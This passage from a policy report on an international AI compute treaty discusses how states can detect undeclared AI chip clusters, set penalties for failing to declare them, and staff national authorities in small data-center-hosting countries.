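Tips are likely to expose a large undeclared cluster but may never expose a rack in a basement, because more people know about the large site. Suppose each person who knows of a cluster has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 10 percent if five people know, 64 percent if 50 know, and 98 percent if 200 know. The 2 percent is invented, and real colleagues influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

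Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers higher for international checks than for domestic ones. A government can use other powers against its own companies, but foreign inspectors may have no other way to learn what that government is hiding.

A domestic whistleblower program needs a confidential channel, protection against dismissal, and a rule that no employment contract or confidentiality agreement can forbid a report to the authority. It should also cover contractors, since an electrician may see more of a cluster than the company's accountants do. Rewards would help, and the American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. But rewards also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and a company could use a report to get a competitor's data hall inspected. Officials should therefore look for support in sales or power records before they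 act on a tip.

### Company records and site visits

Auditing documents costs more because trained staff have to read them. NACWC describes how chemical inspectors draw up a material balance, which compares what a plant bought and made with what it used and sold. For a cluster, an auditor would compare purchase invoices with the asset register, insurance schedule and maintenance contracts. If the company bought 12 servers, insured 12 and declared nine, the auditor would ask about the other three. An audit can reveal a single undeclared server, but only at a company that the authority already has reason to examine, and it can miss equipment that an affiliate bought.

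Persistent questioning about documents can uncover a good deal even when the other side is uncooperative. Syria amended its original chemical weapons declaration 20 times under questioning from the OPCW about gaps and inconsistencies, adding a production facility and four research facilities. Yet 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open at the end of 2024, after more than a decade.

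Site visits are the most expensive check and the most conclusive. According to Scher and colleagues, anyone who walks into a large data center can recognize it. Inspectors can much more easily miss two or three AI servers in a room full of other equipment, and would have to read the model numbers to identify them. The other common error is visiting the wrong site.

A national authority cannot rely on international inspectors to find undeclared operators. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and recommended fuller declarations after 108 of them, but it chose the sites from plants that states had declared. Such inspections test whether a declaration is accurate and can rarely find a missing one. A compute law therefore needs national inspectors who may also enter undeclared sites. The Australian Government's chemical weapons act (1994) provided for national inspectors and included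 a power to seek information for declarations.

### Estimating how many are still missing

The authority will want to know how many clusters it has still not found. Biologists who count fish face the same problem, so they mark and release one catch, then check how many marked fish turn up in a second.

The authority can find undeclared clusters, and estimate how many it has missed, by comparing the declarations with a second list. Suppose operators have declared 400 clusters, and a separate search of sales records finds 200, of which 160 are among the 400. The declarations then include 80 percent of the clusters found in the search. If they include the same share of all clusters, the country has 500. The two lists together contain 440, so about 60 clusters are on neither.

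The authority could also look for undeclared clusters by visiting buildings at random. If it visited 60 randomly chosen buildings out of 1,000 that had enough power for a cluster but no declared one, and found nothing, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 50 of the 1,000 contained a cluster, but it could not conclude that none did.

The two-list estimate will usually be too low. It assumes that a cluster missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second, but an owner who avoids declaring may also have bought the chips through channels that leave few records. The estimate is therefore less reliable for owners who are hiding clusters than for those who forgot to declare them. An authority could reasonably publish it each year as a minimum, along with the method, so that other governments could judge how far to trust the national total.

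## Setting penalties for failure to declare

When a national authority finds an undeclared cluster, it needs the missing declaration more than a fine. Penalties matter mainly for their effect on other owners who are deciding whether to file. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves penalties almost entirely to each state. Article IX requires penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but only for restricted AI research. Article V, which covers cluster declarations, has no penalty clause. Negotiators could extend the wording of Article IX to clusters with few changes.

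### Four kinds of failure

An operator may file late, file an incomplete form, overlook a cluster through carelessness or hide one on purpose. The law can respond with administrative, civil or criminal sanctions. An agency imposes administrative sanctions itself, usually after offering a hearing. A court imposes civil sanctions when the government sues. Criminal sanctions can include prison, so a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The responses below are suggestions.

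| Failure | Example | What officials must prove | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | A university files 12 days after the deadline | The date | Reminder, then a small daily charge with a ceiling |
| Incomplete | A provider leaves out 40 serial numbers | The gap | 14 days to correct it, then the same charge |
| Negligent | A company never checked whether a new server put it over the threshold | Lack of reasonable care | Administrative fine based on the number of chips |
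| Deliberate | An owner divides a cluster among shell companies | Knowledge or recklessness | Larger fine, shutdown and possible prosecution |

American rules on export statistics already set a daily fine for late filing and cap the total. In 2024 the maximum was $1,696 a day and $16,971 in total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. At the maximum daily rate, the fine stops growing after about ten days, so a company that forgot to file for a year would not owe a year of daily fines.

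### What American chemical law provides

Under the CWC Implementation Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, anyone who willfully fails to file a report or keep a record can be fined up to $5,000 for each violation. Obstructing an inspection carries a fine of up to $25,000, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. Anyone who knowingly does either can also go to prison for up to a year. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fines to $9,624 and $48,119, according to eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*. The daily count applies only to obstructing inspections, so the act doesn't expressly increase the fine the longer a report is overdue.

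The word "willfully" applies to the fines as well as the prison term. In *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that in civil statutes the word usually includes reckless violations as well as knowing ones. A company that was merely careless would owe no fine. Export law is stricter. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault.

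A compute law should require willfulness for prison sentences but only negligence for ordinary fines. If fines also required willfulness, a company that had never counted its chips would be safer from penalties than one that had counted them and made a mistake.

### From first letter to final order

The Commerce Department's BIS investigates violations of the chemical rules, and the State Department imposes the fines. BIS's *Enforcement* sets out the procedure.

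| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent to charge, with a draft complaint (optional) | BIS | The letter sets a period for settlement talks |
| Formal notice stating the violation and the fine | State Department, at BIS's request | None |
| Request for a hearing | Company | 15 days |
| Written answer | Company | 30 days after the request |
| Closed hearing and decision | Administrative law judge | At least 30 days' notice of the hearing, unless the parties agree on a date |
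| Review of the decision | Secretary of State | 30 days |
| Appeal to a federal court | Company | 30 days after the final order |

The judge decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. In setting the fine, the judge must consider how serious and blameworthy the violation was, the company's record, its ability to pay, and whether it had an internal compliance program. If the company never requests a hearing, the proposed order becomes final and the company cannot appeal.

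The two departments' rules define the 15-day deadline for requesting a hearing differently. The State Department counts 15 days from the date of the notice, as the statute does, while BIS allows 15 business days from the postmark. A company that relied on the BIS version could lose its right to a hearing. BIS's text also still gives the original fines of $5,000 and $25,000. A compute law should put a single set of enforcement rules in one place.

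This procedure is too slow to stop a training run. A company that used all the time it was allowed could delay a final order by at least 75 days, plus the time the judge took to write a decision. In 75 days, 1,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed could reach the MIRI draft's training limit six times. However, the chemical act also lets the government ask a federal court to stop a violation or order a company to file, and for a large cluster that power would be more useful than the fine.

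Agency hearings also carry a constitutional risk. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury. A fine for failing to file a declaration looks more like the workplace safety penalties that the Court allowed agencies to impose in *Atlas Roofing* (1977). But a fine for a false declaration resembles one for fraud, so Congress might send those cases straight to federal court.

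### A single published case

There is almost no record of how these penalties work in practice. BIS's public list of cases, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations*, has one entry, a March 24, 2011 order against Geomet Technologies. The list appears to be up to date, since the BIS index that includes it also lists foreign boycott cases up to May 2025.

The rules require BIS to publish settlements and draft complaints as well as final orders, so very few cases can have gone beyond informal contact. Chemical companies may comply, officials may resolve problems with a warning, or violations may go unnoticed. BIS issued 227 warning letters in 2011 across all its export enforcement, but that figure does not show how many concerned chemical declarations. One case in nearly 27 years is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, or whether the fines deter anyone.

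### Fines and the price of a cluster

The chemical fines would be trivial for a large AI operator. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, each chip costs $31,250 and a cluster of 10,000 costs about $312 million. The original $5,000 fine is 0.0016 percent of that, and the current $9,624 fine is 0.003 percent. If the chips rented for $2 an hour each, the rental income would cover the current maximum fine in 29 minutes.

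The size of the fine depends largely on what counts as one violation. If each missed 90-day update were a separate violation, the operator would owe about $38,500 a year, which is still trivial. If each undeclared chip were a violation, the operator would owe up to $96 million, or 31 percent of the price of the hardware. An owner of 24 undeclared H100s would owe up to $231,000, which is also 31 percent. A fine per H100-equivalent therefore grows with the size of the cluster, and officials would not have to estimate what second-hand chips are worth.

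### How large a fine must be

In the standard economic model of deterrence, a fine works if

chance of punishment × fine > gain from not declaring

The fine must therefore exceed the gain divided by the chance of punishment. A smaller fine is enough if the authority can also take away the gain, for example by shutting the cluster down before the owner profits from it. An owner who is caught then pays the fine and gains nothing, so the fine needs to exceed only the gain × (1 − chance) ÷ chance. The gains and chances in this table are invented.

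| Owner | Gain from hiding | Chance of punishment | Fine needed | Fine needed if the owner also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm avoiding paperwork | $20,000 | 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Startup hiding 100 H100s | $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $9 million |
| Developer hiding 10,000 H100s | $50 million | 80% | $62.5 million | $12.5 million |

The startup is the hardest to deter. Its chips cost about $3.1 million, so it probably could not pay a $10 million fine, and threatening a larger one would not deter it further. If the chance of punishment rose to 40 percent, a $2.5 million fine would be enough. For clusters of this size, spending money on checking sales records is likely to deter operators more than raising the maximum fine.

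Taking away the gain helps most with large clusters, which are easier to find. Even so, if a developer expected to earn $5 billion from a prohibited model, the fine would have to exceed $1.25 billion with a timely shutdown and $6.25 billion without one. Few companies could pay $6.25 billion, and the people who decided not to declare the cluster might fear prison more than a corporate fine.

The model assumes that owners weigh the expected fine against the benefits of not declaring. It is of little use for a university department that has never heard of the law, which would respond better to a letter than to a fine. It also fails for government-owned clusters, because one part of the state would pay the fine to another. Those cases require discipline for the responsible officials and, ultimately, pressure from other treaty members.

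### Daily, turnover-based and fixed fines

The proposed Data Center Oversight Act would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, according to Edwards. Another bill, the PRICE Act in the U.S. Congress, would fine data centers up to $100,000 a day until they corrected violations of its clean-energy rules.

The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill to shield household electricity rates from data centers, is harsher. According to Congress Docket, violators of its off-grid power rules would pay at least $1 million a day, and a judge could not go below that minimum for a small operator.

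Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can fine a large company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for most violations. For supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the limit is 1 percent or €7.5 million, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures in each case.

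That relief could go to the wrong companies if a compute law copied it. EU law can treat an independent company with fewer than 250 staff as small or medium-sized if its turnover is low, whatever its assets. A startup with 100 employees, €5 million in turnover and 10,000 H100s could therefore face a maximum fine of €150,000, about 0.05 percent of what its chips cost.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act caps fines at €50,000 or €100,000, depending on the duty, and applies to negligent violations too. However, under Germany's general law on regulatory offenses, a fine should exceed the offender's economic gain, and it may exceed the statutory limit if necessary. A court can therefore take away the profit from a violation, but the rule does not increase fines to account for offenders who are never caught.

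The table applies each model to a declaration that is 90 days late, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

| Model | Maximum fine | Share of the price of 24 H100s | Share of the price of 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chemical rules | $9,624 | 1.3% | 0.003% |
| German energy act, before any increase for profit | €100,000 | 13% | 0.03% |
| AI Act, large company | €15 million or more | 20 times the price | 5% or more |
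| Data Center Oversight Act | $90 million | 120 times the price | 29% |
| Chemical fine applied per chip | $9,624 per chip | 31% | 31% |

Only the per-chip fine treats the two owners alike. For deliberate concealment, Congress could borrow from export law, where the maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. The total can exceed that when there are several violations. In April 2026, a California manufacturer accepted a $1.7 million penalty for 18 violations involving about $400,000 of exports (KPMG, *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the penalty. A compute authority could also suspend the penalty for a first offense and collect it if the company missed another filing.

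### Switching the cluster off

Measures other than fines can be fairer as well as faster. For example, the authority could order an operator to switch off its servers until it files. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's shutdown would cost the owner of 10,000 H100s about $3.4 million and the owner of 24 about $8,000. Each would lose about 1.1 percent of the price of its hardware and could end the loss by filing. A shutdown also stops any training run in progress.

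A shutdown order should name particular servers. If the authority cut the power to a shared data hall because one customer had hidden 24 chips, it could also shut down thousands of chips belonging to companies that had filed correctly. Hospitals and other essential services would need an exemption or time to move their work elsewhere. Because the order would take effect before any hearing, the operator should be able to have a judge review it within a few days.

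States could also refuse new chips to an operator with an overdue declaration. The American chemical rules contain a similar sanction, the loss of export privileges, but BIS can use it only against someone convicted of a chemical weapons crime. A ban on supplying chips should be available well before any conviction. It would worry a cloud provider that replaces its hardware every few years, but not a company that already has all the chips it wants.

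China could also suspend a data-center company's telecommunications license. The United States would first have to create a license for covered clusters, which is a much larger step than requiring operators to file a declaration.

### Directors, parents and shell companies

A fine on a company may not affect the person who chose to hide the cluster. BIS's chemical rules expressly make directors and officers liable only for illegal imports in which they knowingly took part, with up to ten years in prison, and have no equivalent for missing declarations. Many British statutes hold a director responsible for a company's offense if the director consented to it or, in some cases, neglected to prevent it. A compute law could reserve prison for directors who consented to the offense or deliberately ignored it, and allow a modest personal fine for a director who signed a declaration without checking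 it. Few people would be willing to sign if they were liable for every clerical error.

Parent companies are harder to fine. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's facility simply because it owns and controls the subsidiary. A developer could therefore put 10,000 rented chips in a subsidiary with no assets and let it go bankrupt when the fine arrived. EU competition law makes this more difficult because, since *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. The parent shares the fine unless it can prove otherwise.

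A compute statute should adopt that presumption explicitly. American export settlements already involve whole corporate groups. In February 2026, for example, BIS settled with a thermal-camera maker and two affiliates for $1 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*. Settlements are weak evidence of what a court would decide, though, because the companies agreed to them.

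### Proportionality for small owners

A fine large enough to deter a cloud provider could ruin a university laboratory. One day's fine under the Data Center Oversight Act could exceed the price of 24 H100s. The U.S. Constitution may also limit such penalties. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawfully his, and the Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it only for failing to report it would be an excessive fine.

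An individual who lost a $750,000 cluster for failing to declare it could make the same argument, especially if they had used the chips only to render films. The government's case would be stronger if the owner had used the chips for prohibited training. Confiscation should therefore require proof of deliberate concealment or illegal use. For a first negligent offense, the authority could charge owners of fewer than 100 H100-equivalents a tenth of the per-chip fine, or about $23,000 for 24 chips.

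### Amnesty for late declarations

A serious objection to heavy fines is that they discourage late disclosure. If a company discovers after 100 days that it overlooked a cluster, and the fine is $1 million a day, coming forward would cost it $100 million. Governments usually address this by reducing the penalty for those who disclose voluntarily. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security gives significant weight to voluntary disclosure when it sets fines for export violations (Federal Register, 2024).

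An owner who thinks only about money will come forward if the reduced fine for doing so is less than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A reduction of just over 20 percent is enough if that chance is 80 percent, but the reduction must exceed 90 percent if the chance is 10 percent. The size of the full fine does not affect this comparison, because doubling it doubles both amounts. Harsh fines therefore discourage disclosure mainly when the reduction is too small or too uncertain.

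Export cases suggest that uncertainty about the consequences of disclosure is a real problem. The engineering company Exyte voluntarily disclosed violations by its subsidiaries and still paid $1.5 million on transactions worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which describes disclosure as a difficult choice for companies. Under the chemical rules, an administrative settlement does not protect a company from criminal charges, because the officials who negotiate it have no authority over prosecutions.

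A compute statute should set the penalty reduction for operators that declare late but voluntarily, and make it binding on prosecutors. For the first year, an operator could owe nothing for a cluster it declared before officials questioned it about that cluster. Daily charges should stop when the operator notifies the authority, even if the full declaration takes another month. The amnesty should not cover prohibited training, because a developer could otherwise finish an illegal run, declare the cluster and keep the model.

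A permanent amnesty would encourage owners to put off declaring until they expected an inspection. After the first year, the reduction in the penalty for declaring late could depend on how easily officials could have found the cluster without help. An owner of 10,000 H100s with an 80 percent chance of being caught might get 25 percent off, while a laboratory with 24 H100s would still need a reduction of more than 90 percent to have a reason to declare.

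## Implementing the treaty in small states with many data centers

Every duty that a compute law puts on companies also makes work for officials, who have to read the filings, ask about gaps and impose fines. A small country may host as many AI chips as a large one but have only two people to do this work. The best evidence on how such countries cope comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The record under the Chemical Weapons Convention

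Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have found it much easier to name a national authority than to pass the laws the treaty requires. As of July 31, 2025, 192 of the 193 members had a national authority, all but Somalia, the same number that the OPCW had counted in 2021. But only 130 had reported laws covering all the initial measures, the minimum for every member. Another 36 had reported laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported no legislation.

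National implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention has still improved greatly since the early 2000s. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims 2003) quotes OPCW figures showing that 59 members, or 41 percent, had reported their implementing measures by the end of 2001. By July 2025, 184 members, or 95 percent, had done so, though some had reported only measures they had yet to adopt. The share of members with laws covering all key areas rose from 28 percent (42 members) in early 2003 to 67 percent in 2025, but these percentages are only roughly comparable because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of members with such laws rose from 107 to 130, or just under two a year. At that pace, the other 63 would need about 33 years.

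The figures count laws on paper, as reported by the governments themselves. The OPCW asks members for an update every year and generally leaves a state's status unchanged if the state does not reply. Kiribati and Niue last updated their entries in 2010, yet both still count among the 130. Of the 27 states with no reported law, only nine answered the 2025 request, so the OPCW knows least about the countries most likely to need help. Some other states reported fewer measures than before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

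Governments mostly give mundane reasons for not legislating. Other bills seem more urgent, ministries disagree, or an election removes the politicians who understood the subject. Offices have few staff, and when people leave, their successors may find no usable records. A few countries have no one qualified to draft the law. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped their earlier drafts and are starting again.

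Even a complete law doesn't guarantee that a state will file on time. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the date each member declared its chemical activities for 2024. Of the 90 members that had activities to declare and had filed by March 2026, 69 met the deadline. The table compares Kenya with five small states that host data centers.

| State | Legislation reported by July 2025 | Declaration for 2024, due March 31, 2025 | Declaration for 2025, due March 31, 2026 |
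|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | All initial measures | April 4 | Missed the deadline after warning of difficulties |
| Ireland | All initial measures | April 2 | Missed the deadline after warning of difficulties |
| Luxembourg | All initial measures | November 24, nothing to declare | Not among those filed on time |
| Bahrain | Some | June 3 | Not among those filed on time |
| Iceland | Some | None listed | None listed |
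| Kenya | None | March 28 | On time |

Kenya met both deadlines without a law on the convention, presumably by relying on other laws or on companies' goodwill. Iceland may have had nothing to declare. A delay of a few days does little harm in a yearly system, but Luxembourg was 238 days late in reporting that it had no declarable activities. Under the MIRI draft's 90-day cycle, a state that late with its first update would also have missed the next two.

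A weak national authority would do more damage under a compute treaty than under a chemical weapons treaty. Few companies would build a chemical plant in a country just because its declaration office was understaffed, but an operator that wanted to avoid attention could ship a few hundred chips there within weeks.

### Singapore

Singapore has less land than New York City, but its government put its data-center capacity at more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2024. American cloud companies run some of the largest sites, alongside local firms such as Singtel and Keppel. Singapore Customs controls exports of sensitive goods and is the agency best placed to see chips arrive and leave. It also includes the national authority for chemical weapons, which handles chemical declarations.

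Singapore is also about to license its data centers. In September, its digital ministry introduced a bill with two licensing regimes, one for the security and resilience of major data centers and cloud services, and the other for the environmental sustainability of data centers (MDDI, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, 2026). Parliament passed the bill on October 7 (Lee, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, 2026).

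Singapore's security license applies to colocation and cloud data centers with at least 10 megawatts of critical IT load, and to cloud providers with average annual revenue of at least S$100 million from the services covered, according to W.Media's *Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces licensing requirements* (2026). If the law lets the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, add reporting conditions to these licenses, Singapore could collect chip counts from its largest sites soon after joining a treaty.

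The licenses would not produce a full register, because a data center below the 10-megawatt threshold could still hold up to about 7,800 H100s. Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Singapore proposes digital infrastructure bill for data centres and cloud services* put the environmental license's threshold in the consultation draft at three megawatts, or about 2,350 H100s, which is still far above the MIRI threshold of 16. The security regime also has a different purpose. MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* defined a major service partly by the effects of losing it and covered services to users in Singapore. A cluster that trained models only for a company abroad could fail without affecting those users, but it would matter just as much to the treaty. Singapore would therefore need a separate duty to declare clusters based on their number of chips, and the IMDA could administer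 it.

### Ireland

Data centers in Ireland used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. That is an average of about 875 megawatts. Their share of metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 23 percent in 2025. The figures do not show how much of the electricity AI chips used, but 1 percent of the average power would run about 6,900 H100s.

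Identifying data centers takes some work, even for the government. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) has no separate category for them in its electricity data, so its staff search for the names of known operators, read industry reports and examine customers with high consumption. A compute authority could start with the EU's energy filings, and could also use the CSO's results if the law on statistics allowed the office to share them.

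Ireland has capable regulators, but none is an obvious choice to handle compute declarations. The Health and Safety Authority, which inspects workplaces, handles chemical weapons declarations. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities sets the terms on which data centers connect to the grid. Neither has had much reason to learn how to count AI chips. As an EU member, Ireland could leave the declaration form, the portal and much of the checking to the EU, under the division of work suggested earlier.

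Ireland's greater difficulty is the pressure to be lenient with large companies, which is already visible in its data protection cases. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have large data centers in Ireland, and a few American companies pay much of the country's corporation tax.

### Iceland

Iceland's cold climate and cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power attract data centers. Foreign investors are prominent there. For example, the French investment firm Ardian bought Verne, one of the main operators, in 2024. The country has about 400,000 people, fewer than many cities that have their own data-center planning staff.

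Iceland has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, but its legislation still covers only some of the initial measures. It has told the OPCW that it is working on a draft. Iceland is wealthy and politically stable, but the OPCW says that the few Western members without complete laws have trouble making the subject a priority, which is understandable in a country with little chemical industry.

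The same reasoning would be risky for compute, because a company could fill a 10-megawatt hall within months. The hall's 7,800 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a day and a half. Iceland's electronic communications office could take on the register, since it already supervises network security. But a few new posts would be a noticeable expense for an office that size.

### How many officials a register needs

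Suppose a small country has 150 covered clusters. Operators file four times a year for each cluster, and an officer needs two days to check a filing, query anything unusual and enter the result. That makes 1,200 staff-days a year. If an officer has 200 working days a year after leave and training, the authority needs six officers just for regular filings. The table adds two other tasks. All the inputs are invented.

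| Task | Calculation | Staff-days a year | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular filings | 150 clusters × 4 filings × 2 days | 1,200 | 6 |
| Transfer notices | 150 clusters × 6 notices × half a day | 450 | 2.25 |
| Inspections | 75 visits × 2 officers × 3 days | 450 | 2.25 |
| Total | | 2,100 | 10.5 |

The total excludes legal work, rental reports and the search for undeclared clusters. Some countries need only two people to staff their national authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An authority of that size could check the regular filings of 50 clusters, but would have no time for other work.

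The authority's workload could also rise above its yearly average at filing time. If all 150 companies filed on the same day and the authority had a month to check the filings before the state's own update, it would need 15 officers to complete 300 staff-days of work in about 20 working days. Those officers would then have too little to do for the next two months. The regulations could avoid this by staggering the deadlines so that a third of the companies file each month. Some figures in each national update would then be up to three months old, but notices of transfers would correct the most important ones.

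Staff turnover further raises the number of officers needed. If two of the six officers left each year and their replacements took six months to learn the work, the office would lose the equivalent of one officer's work each year.

Software would help more than a modest increase in staff. Many quarterly filings would report no change. If the portal accepted 400 of the 600 filings automatically, reviewing the other 200 would take 400 staff-days, which would require two officers instead of six. But an operator hiding new chips would also report no change, so officials would still have to check some of those 400 at random.

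### Model laws and mentoring

International organizations usually offer governments help with drafting laws. In *National Implementation Measures*, VERTIC, a London nonprofit that specializes in checking and implementing treaties, offers states free help with laws on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its staff reminded the annual conference of the convention's members in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025) that the duty to legislate applies to every state.

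A model law would save a small government months of work, but experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that drafting is seldom what keeps a state from passing a law. Of the 27 states with no reported legislation under the convention, 25 already have a draft, and some of these drafts have been stalled for years.

The OPCW has therefore begun trying to persuade politicians as well as reviewing draft laws. In the year to July 2025, it commented on legislation from six states and held detailed review sessions with Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe. It also brought together officials from 23 African states to practice arguing for the law in role-play exercises. In July it invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, which had joined the convention 21 years earlier, to its headquarters to discuss the country's bill. The delegation included three members of parliament.

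The results are hard to measure. Only two states, the Philippines and Samoa, moved into the group with complete laws that year. They moved after the OPCW reviewed their latest submissions, so the change may partly reflect better reporting of existing laws.

The OPCW also pairs experienced national authorities with weaker ones. India has exchanged visits with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. Mentoring would probably be more useful for compute than a model law, because a new officer could watch someone check a real filing. But choosing a mentor would be more delicate, because an American mentor would be advising the officials who supervise American cloud companies, and a neighboring country might be competing for the same data centers. Retired inspectors or staff of the treaty body would have fewer conflicts of interest.

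### Lighter duties for states with few clusters

A treaty could also require less of states that have little to declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this through small quantities protocols, which suspend most inspection rules for a state with very little nuclear material and no nuclear facility. As a result, dozens of governments don't have to run a system that would have almost nothing in it.

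Under the original small quantities protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state did not have to give the agency an opening inventory, and the agency could not normally inspect, so it had no good way to confirm that the state still qualified. The IAEA's board tightened the terms in 2005, but the change applied to states with an existing protocol only if they agreed to it. Saudi Arabia kept the old terms while it built a research reactor and gave them up only in 2024.

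An exemption like the original nuclear one would give operators a reason to move chips to exempt states. A safer version would let a state file less often but leave its other duties in place. A country with a single university cluster of 24 H100s could send one short update a year, but it would still have to admit inspectors and have a law requiring any new operator to declare before switching on. The concession should end automatically once other members' export reports show that more than, say, 500 chips have gone to the country, so that the treaty body doesn't have to wait for an overworked office to notice that its own country no longer qualifies.

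### Shared offices and direct filing

Small neighboring states could run a joint office. Five states with 30 clusters each would have 240 staff-days of regular filings apiece, slightly more than one officer can do. If each state hired two officers, they would employ ten in total. A joint office could do the same work with six, who would see enough filings to become good at it.

Five Caribbean states have shared a telecommunications authority since 2000. It advises on licenses and rules, while each country's own commission issues the licenses. A shared compute office could work the same way, checking operators' filings and leaving each government to order inspections and impose fines. Every participating state would still need to pass a law, and a delay in one could leave a gap in the regional register. The members might also disagree over how strictly to treat an operator choosing between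 two of them for its next site.

Companies could instead file directly with the treaty body, as European nuclear operators file with the European Commission. The treaty body's staff would check the filings first and pass on only those that needed follow-up. If a tenth of the 600 filings in the example did, the national authority would have 60 to deal with, which would take 120 staff-days. This would leave the authority with less work than any other remedy, although it would still have to handle the transfer notices and inspections.

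Direct filing would weaken the host state's sovereignty, because a foreign-based organization would learn about a company's chips at the same time as the host government, or earlier. Some governments would refuse for that reason alone, and those with military customers in commercial data centers would have a stronger case for refusing. But a state that has no staff to read the filings has only nominal control over them when it forwards them itself. The treaty could make direct filing optional, give the host a copy of every filing, and let it resume handling filings after six months' notice. The host would keep the power to punish violations in any case, so it would still have to legislate.

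### Paying for the office without handing it to operators

Fees would let a small state hire officers without taking money from schools or hospitals. If each officer cost $120,000 a year (an invented figure), the 10.5 officers in the table would cost $1.26 million a year. A flat fee would charge each of the 150 clusters $8,400, which a cloud provider would hardly notice but a university might resent. If the country had 50,000 declared H100-equivalents, a fee of $25.20 on each would raise the same amount. An owner of 24 H100-equivalents would then pay about $600, and an owner of 10,000 would pay $252,000.

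The per-chip fee is fairer, but a single company would then supply a fifth of the authority's budget. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is already a danger in a small country, where most people who understand AI hardware work for an operator or hope to. The fees should therefore go to the treasury, and parliament should set the authority's budget separately, so that the budget would not shrink if the largest payer moved its chips abroad.

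The government may also own or run some of the data centers it regulates. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, is the largest shareholder in Singtel, which runs data centers. Sims recounts how campaigners in Britain won a clause applying the Chemical Weapons Act to public servants as it applies to everyone else, and he urges all member states to do the same. A compute law in a small state should likewise cover state-owned companies and ministries that run their own clusters.

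Outside inspectors offer some protection against regulatory capture, because a company that can pressure a minister in Dublin or Reykjavík has less influence over a team from several countries. They can also help the host government when an operator threatens to build its next data center elsewhere, because officials can answer that every other member must admit the same inspectors. That answer is convincing only if the treaty body does inspect the other members, including the large ones.
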